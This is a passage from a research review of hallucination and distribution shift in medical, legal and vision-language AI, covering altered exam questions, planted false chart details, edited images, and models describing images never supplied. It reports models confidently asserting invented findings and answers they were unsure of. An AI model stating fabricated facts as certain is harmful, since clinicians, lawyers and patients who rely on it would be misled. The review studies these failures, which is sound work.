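A more demanding test removes the correct answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a public set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and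 GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the article's text and table are inconsistent about which model lost how much.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through a case would score the same on both versions, so the drop suggests that the models rely on familiar patterns of answers. This argument is only partly convincing, because the altered questions are probably harder for people too. A model can get the original question right by choosing the most plausible option, but on the altered question it has to reject every specific option, including a reasonable second-best treatment. The article reports no human scores on the altered questions, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the added difficulty. The reference distribution is the published form of the questions, and the models failed by choosing wrong answers. Choosing "None of the other answers" is not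 abstention, because it asserts that the other options are wrong.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, removed all the answer options and tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across 2,576 questions, the mean accuracy of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two MedGemma models, which are specialized for medicine, had the largest drops, 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each written answer with the answer key, and an independent expert who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49.

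Some of this drop may come from questions that have many right answers once the options are removed. The anatomy question above, for example, asks which artery is not a branch of the external carotid, and a judge with only one answer in the key would mark most right answers wrong. But the losses were also large on MedBullets, a set of clinical cases, where MedGemma 4B lost 28 points, close to the average. Without options, the model writes out a diagnosis or treatment, and it hallucinates when it states a wrong one as fact. Such errors are closer to what a doctor would see than a wrong letter is.

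Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for signs that the models had seen the questions in training. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus did so for 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna for 25.9%. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options. Familiarity therefore seems to help, but every model got most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct. The test is rough because a model can infer a question from distinctive options or fail to reconstruct one it did see in training, and some questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

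### False details in the prompt

A patient's chart can contain mistakes, and a model may build on them. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 patient cases, each with one invented detail, and gave them to six models. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives as examples a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely token each time, did not significantly improve the results.

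Invented terms should be absent from the pretraining text, so this is one of the few experiments in which outsiders can be fairly sure that part of the input is new to a commercial model. The models fabricated answers. Any explanation of a high serum neurostatin level is false because the lab test doesn't exist, but a detector that only looks for contradictions between the answer and the chart could miss the error because the chart does mention the test.

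In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. With a warning prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.7%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o in the original study. GPT-5 seems able to flag a suspicious detail but often doesn't without a warning in the prompt. A hospital considering such a prompt would also want to know how often it makes the model treat a real but rare test as invented.

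A 2026 follow-up in *The Lancet Digital Health* used more realistic material. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing health misinformation, including real discharge notes with one false recommendation added. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. Appeals to authority made the models more likely to accept a false claim, while most other fallacious arguments made them less likely to.

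*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other recent models by adding to each question one false sentence that supported a wrong option. Across 11 model configurations, mean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Just over half of the originally correct answers became wrong, and most of these switched to the option the false sentence supported. When the sentence seemed to come from an authority such as a guideline, 69.5% of correct answers became wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning effort scored 83.5% on the original questions and 29.9% on the altered ones.

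Zhou and colleagues then gave the models a true sentence supporting the correct option and a false sentence supporting each of the other options. Accuracy recovered to 70.5%, almost its original level. However, 18.7% of the originally correct answers still became wrong, while the true sentence corrected nearly as many other answers.

The reference distribution for these tests is the original exam questions, and the failure is a wrong choice based on a false premise. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer remained correct in 84.3% of reviews, so some of the changed answers may be defensible.

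### New rules and other jurisdictions

A model often cannot tell a false guideline from a real one published after its training ended. In *MedMisBench*, the original answer is supposed to stay correct throughout, so a model could ignore every added sentence without lowering its score. In practice, that model would also ignore a new dosing limit or a shortened filing deadline. A test for professional use should therefore include both real and false updates, and score models on whether they follow only the real ones.

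None of the experiments above altered a statute or moved a case to another jurisdiction. The regional tests in LENS compared English prompts from places such as Paris and Tokyo but did not ask which law applied there. A simple legal experiment would give the model a statute that allows six years to sue, ask whether someone can still sue over a breach from five years ago, then change "six" to "four" and ask again. If the model answers yes both times, its second answer is a hallucination. It is also an out-of-distribution error if the model failed because the four-year rule was unfamiliar.

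A change of country does not always lower accuracy. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 national medical exams. This was not a controlled comparison, because the questions also differed from those in American exams, and the models had probably seen a lot of Japanese medical text. Law varies more between countries than medicine does, so this result offers little reassurance about legal work.

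Seegmiller and Preum cite a reading-comprehension study in which Wu and colleagues tested models on passages whose wording had naturally changed since the models' pretraining. Performance fell by up to 70%. The reference distribution in that study is the pretraining text, whereas the months in LENS refer to fine-tuning data.

### Differences that nobody measured

A hospital that starts using a model in a new clinic may have graded answers for its old cases but none for the new ones. A standard way to predict the new error rate is to reweight the old results. For example, if a model erred on 10% of short notes and 30% of long ones, and 80% of the old notes were short, its overall error rate was 14%. If only half of the new notes are short, the predicted error rate is 20%.

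That prediction assumes that the new short notes are as easy as the old short ones, and likewise for the long ones. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, describe two ways in which this can fail. The notes may differ in something outside the text, such as who wrote them. Or the difference may be in the text but missing from the numerical representation that the software uses to compare notes. The resulting error in the prediction is called omitted-variable bias. They show that, under standard assumptions, this bias is at most

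ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The hospital can calculate the last two terms from its data. σ measures how badly the visible features predict individual errors, and ν is larger when the reweighting relies heavily on a few cases. In the example, they are about 0.34 and 1.25. The other three terms depend on the omitted variables. C_Y measures how much those variables would help to predict errors, C_D measures how much they would help to tell the old notes from the new, and ρ measures how strongly the two effects are correlated. The hospital cannot calculate these terms without the omitted variables, so it has to assume a plausible value for their product. If it assumes 0.1, the error rate in the new clinic could be as high as 24.2%.

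Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael tested GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems that it had probably seen in training, and on two altered versions. One changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed for a solution. GPT-4.1 did worse on both than the standard adjustment predicted, and the gap was larger when the logic had changed. When they used several weaker models to compare the problem sets, they found almost no difference between the original problems and those with new logic. A detector of unfamiliar inputs built on one of those models would probably treat the problems with new logic as familiar.

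Something similar may have happened with the user types in LENS, where prompts that looked fairly similar led to heavy losses. LENS was not designed to find hidden differences, so this is only one possible explanation.

### Cause and realism

If a model's accuracy is lower on edited questions than on the originals over many pairs, the edit very likely caused the drop, but it can be unclear which part of the edit was responsible. For example, replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" removes a familiar phrase and also makes the question harder. An experimenter could separate these effects by making the same replacement in newly written questions that no model has seen. If accuracy fell just as far, memory of the published questions would not explain the drop.

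LENS uses real prompts, but people in Tokyo and California differ in topics, phrasing and command of English at once, so nobody can tell which difference caused the losses.

Edited questions may also be unlike anything that happens in a clinic. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 used scenarios designed to resemble real clinical interactions. They classed the original study of planted details as implausible because its designers set out to deceive the model. That seems a little harsh, since a garbled test name can get into a chart by accident and a model would read it the same way. But accidental errors may look different from invented terms, and they are certainly rarer in charts than in a test where every case contains one. If one chart in 500 contained such a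 detail and a model elaborated on it 65% of the time, it would make about 1.3 errors per 1,000 charts. To estimate its own rate, a hospital would have to check how often such details appear in its charts.

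## Experiments that change or remove the image

A vision-language model can base its answer on the picture or on what it learned in training about pictures of that kind. Researchers can find out which it used by editing or removing the picture and asking the same question.

Suppose a model trains on photographs of dogs with questions about how many legs they have, and 99 of every 100 dogs have four. A model that always answers "four" is right 99% of the time without using the image, so training does little to teach it to count. Researchers call the expectation that dogs have four legs a language prior, although models can learn it from images as well as text. When a user shows the model a dog that has lost a leg, it may still answer "four" just as fluently. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that models learn this shortcut because they can often predict the right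 words without the image.

### Counting invented objects

The older tests count objects that a model mentions but the picture does not contain. One of them, CHAIR, compares a model's caption with the objects that people have labelled in the photograph and with captions that people wrote for it. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) defines two versions:

CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

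CHAIR_s = sentences with an invented object / all sentences

If ten one-sentence captions mention 40 objects, including four invented ones spread across three captions, CHAIR_i is 10% (4 of 40 objects) and CHAIR_s is 30% (3 of 10 captions).

CHAIR can only detect objects on a fixed list, as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out. The usual photograph collection, MSCOCO, has labels for 80 kinds of object. Chandeliers aren't among them, so a model that invents one isn't penalized. A model can also improve its score by writing less. An X-ray report that left out a nodule and invented nothing would get a perfect CHAIR score. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of labelled objects that the caption mentions.

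*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) criticized CHAIR for favouring short captions and depending on how the instruction is worded. It proposed POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the picture, so POPE can detect missed objects as well as invented ones. *Nullu* (2024) describes three ways of choosing the absent objects: at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The last is the best test of a language prior because it would, for example, ask about a mouse when a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard but no mouse.

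Some of POPE's labels are wrong, and *RePOPE* (2025) found that correcting them notably changed the ranking of models. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) found a plate labelled as a bowl, and a table that even people could not confidently call a dining table. POPE is still used, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), but it covers only whether an object exists. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also lists wrong attributes and relations between objects. A model that correctly reports a nodule but puts it in the wrong lung would pass a POPE-style question.

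### OODBench: objects that do not fit the scene

OODBench asks about objects that are present but look unusual or don't fit the scene, whereas POPE's hardest questions are about objects that would fit but are absent. Lin and colleagues took labelled photographs of everyday scenes and city streets from four public collections. They used two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each photograph matched the name of each object in it. They flagged a photograph-object pair if its score was below 0.05 or if another object's name scored higher. They called a pair "hard" if both models flagged it and "simple" if only one did, and checked samples by hand. For comparison, they drew random pairs that neither model had flagged.

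Each pair gave two questions, one asking whether the image contains the object and one asking whether it does not, so a model that always says yes scores 50%. The benchmark has about 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard questions. The table gives the accuracy of the ten models tested.

| Model | Not flagged | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
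| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8% | 63.0% | 60.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Accuracy was 22 to 33 percentage points lower on hard pairs than on unflagged ones. The models tested are all older, so current ones may do better. GPT-4o also counted objects correctly less often in hard cases (36%) than in unflagged ones (48%).

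The errors on flagged pairs are missed objects, because the object is always in the picture. GPT-4o answered "no" to 29% of the direct questions about hard pairs. Its published precision and recall imply that it also wrongly answered "yes" to about 41% of the negative questions. So for at least 12% of the hard pairs, it answered "yes" to both questions, meaning that the object was both present and absent. Some of the drop therefore comes from trouble with the word "not" rather than from failing to detect the object. A wrong "no" is a hallucination because it is a false statement about the picture, but a test that counts only invented objects would miss it.

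Whether unfamiliarity caused the errors is less clear. Lin and colleagues applied the same selection to MSCOCO's training photographs and examined the text that 50 open models had seen with them. For 49 of the models, they estimated that this text mentioned the object in at most 5% of flagged pairs. The photographs were therefore familiar, but the models had rarely learned to connect them with those objects. For GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data are secret, the main evidence is that their accuracy fell about as much as the open models' did. Relying on that drop comes close to calling an input out-of-distribution because the model gets it wrong.

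A simpler explanation is that the objects are small or half hidden. To test this, Lin and colleagues collected objects that were difficult for standard object-detection software. GPT-4o scored 82.5% on these and 70.5% on the hard pairs from the same collection, but LLaVA-NeXT scored higher on the hard pairs. Only 206 of the 5,079 hard pairs were also difficult for the software. This is good evidence that the two sets differ, but an object at the edge of a scene can be both hard to see and rarely mentioned.

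Lin and colleagues also argue that their data differ from hallucination data because step-by-step reasoning, a common remedy for hallucination, did not reliably help. This argument is weak, since step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy on hard pairs by 9 to 10 points for Gemini and the two InternVL models. It also cut GPT-4o's accuracy on unflagged pairs to 78%, so its harm was not specific to unfamiliar data.

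### Images that contradict common knowledge

Editing one detail of a familiar picture gives a cleaner test of language priors. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had an image generator add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and kept only images in which the extra leg was clear. They also edited logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a set of unedited pictures, but they counted the edited animals' legs correctly only 2.1% of the time. Across all seven kinds of image, their mean accuracy was 17.1%, and about three quarters of their answers were the ones common knowledge would suggest.

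*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures. The models' mean accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the edits were easy to see. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on edited ones, a drop that testing on ordinary pictures alone would not have revealed.

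When the models got an edited picture wrong, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. If they were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers would have varied more. They gave the usual number more often when parts had been removed (64% to 67% of pictures) than when parts had been added (22% to 36%). They were therefore more likely to count a part that wasn't there, such as a fourth leg on a three-legged dog, than to overlook an extra one, such as a dog's fifth leg.

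Both teams found that the models encoded at least some of the information they needed. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoders, the parts of the models that turn a picture into numbers, and it was right 95.3% of the time on the leg-counting task. Alzahrani and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave 35% more weight to the edited region when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. When they increased that weight, accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. This suggests that the models do not fully use the information they encode, but such a small gain leaves most of the errors unexplained.

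Recognizing the familiar subject seems to trigger the usual answer. Removing the background from Vo and colleagues' images raised mean accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%. Replacing a word such as "parrot" with "animal" in the *CounterCount* questions made almost no difference, so the models did not need the subject's name in the question. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw, accuracy on edited images rose by only 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points.

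The reference distribution in these experiments is ordinary pictures of the same subjects, and the edited pictures are clearly unusual by comparison. But the models fail because they respond to the ordinary features of the picture. A five-legged dog still looks mostly like a dog, so a detector that judges an image's overall appearance might also miss it.

### Images the model never received

A model that relies on its expectations may answer questions about an image it was never given. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them with no image attached. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing any doubt. The researchers call this a mirage. When they added an instruction to rely on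 "the visual evidence in the data", most models described the missing image 90% to 100% of the time.

The invented details can be very specific. When asked about signs of diabetic eye disease without being given a retinal image, Gemini 2.5 Pro described small haemorrhages and their position on the retina. GPT-5 wrote a structured X-ray report, reporting no acute abnormality, which would be a dangerous error if the real X-ray showed a collapsed lung.

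Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It named a disease much more often than it reported a normal result or declined to answer, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. The test was somewhat harsh because the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached. But this could happen in a hospital if software recorded an attachment and then failed to send it. The models' consumer apps noticed missing images more often than the versions for programmers did, but only when the prompt didn't mention an attachment.

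If a model describes an image it was never given, the description is unsupported, so it is a hallucination in the usual sense, even if the diagnosis happens to be right. Asadi and colleagues distinguish such mirages from hallucinations because the model invents the whole input rather than a detail of it.

Models can also do well on image tests without the images. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, across six benchmarks. This figure slightly overstates the problem, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right. A better example is MicroVQA, a microscopy test with up to five options per question. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them, far above the roughly 20% expected from guessing.

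Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the leading vision-language models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that many answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions and options, so a high score on that benchmark isn't good evidence that a model uses the X-rays. The result is also weak evidence of the text-only model's medical skill, since it cannot read an X-ray.

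They tried to fix such tests by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left only 23% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell to 15.4%, which is below chance. The deletion itself explains part of this fall, because it removes questions whose text suggests the right answer and keeps those whose text suggests a wrong one. But a model that read the images well should still have done much better than chance on the remaining questions.

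Training can reduce mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes them to the training objective, under which models never learn how to respond when the image is missing or irrelevant. Its method trains models to decline in such cases. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the rate of mirages on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared. The remaining ones occurred when the image was wrong but of the right type, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The trained models also refused some valid images.

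### Medical scans

Medical images can also conflict with what a model expects to see. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested models on original and edited images from several fields. On medical images, GPT-5's accuracy was 60.8% on the originals and 31.5% on the edited ones. For 66.3% of the edited images, it gave the answer that is usually true. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell less, from 47.6% to 41.5%. Both models made many errors on the originals, so ignoring the edit may not explain every wrong answer on the edited images. The effect varies by field, and GPT-5 did better on edited industrial images than on the originals. The published error categories show whether a wrong answer matched the expected one, but not whether the model invented a finding, missed one or mislabeled one.

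None of the experiments above compares scans from different hospitals, machines or patient groups, so their results are a poor guide to how a model will perform when a hospital replaces its scanner. Another hospital may have older or sicker patients as well as different machines. To isolate the effect of the machine, researchers would need to scan the same patients on both machines, or match patients by disease and severity.

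They would also need to count each kind of error separately. Suppose a model reads 200 films, 50 of which show a collapsed lung. It misses 5 collapses and falsely reports 15 on the old machine, but misses 15 and falsely reports 5 on the new one. Its accuracy is 90% on both machines, but it misses three times as many collapsed lungs on the new one.

Answers about a disease that was absent from training are also difficult to grade, because a vision-language model can write anything instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels as a classifier does. It might name the wrong disease, leave the finding out, or describe an unusual shadow without naming the disease. The description may be the most useful answer to a radiologist, but a grader who looks only for the disease's name would mark it wrong.

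### An unfamiliar image or an ignored one

Suppose a model writes "no collapsed lung" about a chest X-ray that shows one. If the patient was lying down, the unfamiliar position may have caused the error. If the patient was upright, as usual, the hospital can run the model again without the X-ray. An unchanged report suggests that the model didn't use the X-ray the first time, but doesn't prove it, since the model may have used it and missed the collapse. Substituting several X-rays with large, obvious collapses is more informative. If the report still doesn't change, the model is probably not using the X-ray at all.

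A similar comparison can be run during normal use. Asadi and colleagues report that a heart-imaging system that checked its component models this way reduced its mirage rate to zero and kept its diagnostic accuracy. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also compares answers with and without the image, but treats the result as only a proxy for whether the model ignored the image. It also tests whether the same behaviour can be detected from the model's internal numbers.

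The two causes can combine, as with the five-legged dog, where the image is unusual and the model overlooks the unusual part. But they need different checks. A detector that examines only the image could flag the film of the patient lying down. It would pass the upright film and an ordinary film from the wrong patient, because neither is unusual. Simple software can confirm that a film is attached and carries the right patient's name. To find out whether the model ignored the right film, someone has to compare the report with the film or test whether the report changes when the film does.

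## Graded tests on medical, legal and financial tasks

Researchers also grade models on the kinds of task that professionals would give them. These tests are closer to ordinary work than edited exam questions are. But few compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, so most measure hallucination and not the effect of distribution shift.

### Current rates on factual questions

*AA-Omniscience* tests how well models recall facts. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business. When the testing company Artificial Analysis announced *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, all but three of the models it had tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

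The best models now do much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, yet Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly at its highest effort setting. It also has the highest net score, 67 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%.

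The hallucination rate can be calculated from these figures in three ways. Wrong answers make up 12% of all questions, 13% of the questions the model tried to answer, and about 57% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis publishes the last rate, which is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. The 12% rate is more useful to a lawyer about to ask a question, and the 13% rate to one deciding whether to trust an answer.

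The table includes the same calculation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on a new model), says that Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. The calculation assumes that the rest of its answers were wrong.

| | Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard |
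|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 60.1% |
| Declined, unsure or partly answered | 9% | 12.9% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 12% | 27.0% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 13% | 31% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 57% | 68% |

By Artificial Analysis' formula, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, although its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model can score well by this formula while knowing very little, as long as it declines most of the questions it can't answer. For example, a model that gets 20 out of 100 questions right, gets 3 wrong and declines 77 has a rate of about 4%, because it answered 3 of the 80 questions it didn't get right. But 3 of its 23 answers are wrong, or 13%, the same share as for Fable 5.2.

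Which of these two models is better depends on how serious an error is. The net score deducts one point per error, which matches the grading that Kalai and colleagues proposed for a confidence target of 0.5. On that scale, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the imaginary model 17. At a target of 0.9, the deduction is nine points per error, and the scores become −29 and −7. Fable 5.2 might decline more questions if its instructions mentioned such a penalty, so these scores are not a forecast. Still, a hospital that considers one wrong dose worse than nine missing answers should not choose a model by net score.

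Newer models do not always hallucinate less. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination. When testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

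Some questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 are public, so they could have entered the models' training data, while others are private. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points, which suggests that publication gave the models little help. The private questions presumably cover the same topics as the public ones, so this comparison tests for leaked questions but not for the effects of distribution shift.

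Error rates also depend on whether graders count individual claims or whole replies. Aigazine reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of its claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. These figures are compatible because a reply usually makes several claims. For example, if a reply makes eight claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.992⁸, or about 6.2%.

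### Clinical notes

The same arithmetic helps explain why published hallucination rates for medical notes range from under 2% to over 40%. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from medical consultation notes written by language models. The clinicians marked 1.47% of the sentences (about 191) as hallucinated and classed 44% of those as major, meaning that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%, but it was calculated as a share of sentences in the consultation transcripts, since a missing fact has no sentence in the note.

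Doctors sign whole notes, however. If every note had 30 sentences and errors occurred independently, 36% of notes would contain a hallucination and 18% a major one. The true shares are probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster in difficult consultations.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 write discharge summaries from physicians' notes on 100 randomly chosen emergency visits in San Francisco, with an instruction not to add anything. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the original note. They found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries, omissions of relevant information in 47%, and statements that contradicted the note in 10%. Only 33% had no errors. Of the summaries written by the older GPT-3.5-turbo, 64% contained hallucinations.

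Williams and colleagues used "hallucination" only for information that was not in the note, and counted contradictions separately as inaccuracies. If both count as hallucinations, between 42% and 52% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one.

The gap between 42% here and 1.47% in the study by Asgari and colleagues is mostly due to the studies counting hallucinations differently. The residents' comments list 48 separate hallucinations in GPT-4's 100 summaries. The median summary had 235 words, or about 16 sentences of 15 words each, so roughly 3% of sentences were hallucinated, about twice the rate that Asgari and colleagues found.

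Part of the remaining difference may come from the hospital having blanked out identifying details in the notes to protect patients' privacy. GPT-4's attempts to fill these gaps produced 15 of the 48 hallucinations. Without those 15, between 27% and 33% of the summaries would have contained a hallucination. But one of the 15 was the most dangerous error in the study, in which GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine. Ordinary charts don't have blanked-out details, but they are often missing information, and a model could fill those gaps too.

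Most of the other hallucinations concerned what should happen after the visit. GPT-4 added specialist appointments that nobody had arranged (11 cases) and warnings about when to return to the hospital (7 cases). A senior physician rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7. Hallucinations averaged 0.42 and omissions 0.67. Of the three errors rated 4 or higher, one was the invented stroke and two were omissions, including one where GPT-4 left out that staff had activated the emergency procedure for a suspected stroke.

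The study did not vary how familiar the notes were, so it does not measure the effect of distribution shift. All the notes came from one emergency department, and Williams and colleagues excluded very long notes and patients who were admitted. More complicated cases might well produce more errors. They also did not compare the summaries with ones written by doctors, who make mistakes and omit things too.

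Audits of model-written clinical notes tend to appear after newer models have replaced the ones tested. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both long superseded when the paper appeared in July 2026. The models wrote progress notes from transcripts of five simulated intensive care rounds, in which several clinicians discuss a patient. Physicians divided each case into roughly 100 items, including any unsupported additions in the notes, and checked how each model handled each one.

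Upgrading to Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut omissions from 21.6% of items to 9.3% and raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. But unsupported additions rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, or from about one per case to four, which a hospital tracking only overall accuracy would have missed. With only five cases, the rise was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

Verma and colleagues refined their instructions to the models using only one of the five cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 69% accurate on that case during the refinement and averaged 69% across all five afterwards, which suggests that the instructions also worked on the other four. However, all five cases came from the same kind of simulation, so the study does not really test distribution shift.

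Software that writes notes from a conversation can also introduce errors by transcribing speech incorrectly. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, had Google's NotebookLM transcribe 12 practice consultations between medical students and people trained to play patients. It got 3.3% of the words wrong or left them out. On average, 19 errors per consultation changed the meaning, and eight of those involved medical terms. It also got drug names wrong, such as atorvastatin and lisinopril. The error rate was higher for the patients' words (7.2%) than for the students' (1.9%), which is worrying because patients describe the symptoms.

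If transcription software mishears a drug name and the note repeats it, a detector that compares the note with the transcript will mark the note as fully supported, even though it is false. Someone would have to check the recording or ask the patient to find the error.

Nolan and Burke had people re-enact six of the consultations with a better recording setup, which reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The re-enactments also left out overlapping speech, which accounted for about 19% of the word errors in the original recordings, so the reduction was not due to clearer sound alone.

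### Legal research tools

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that early general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries on average. They did worse on decisions by lower courts and on less prominent cases. Court level and prominence are rough measures of familiarity, because famous decisions appear in much more training text, so the study varied familiarity to some extent. But obscure decisions are rare facts of a familiar kind, so the result is not good evidence about distribution shift.

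Legal publishers tried to solve the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations on this basis. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims by putting 202 questions to three commercial tools and grading the answers by hand (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). Another grader checked a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

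An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused, missed the question or gave no citations for its main claims. The last column of the table shows hallucinated answers as a share of all answers except incomplete ones.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, out of complete answers |
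|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | about half |

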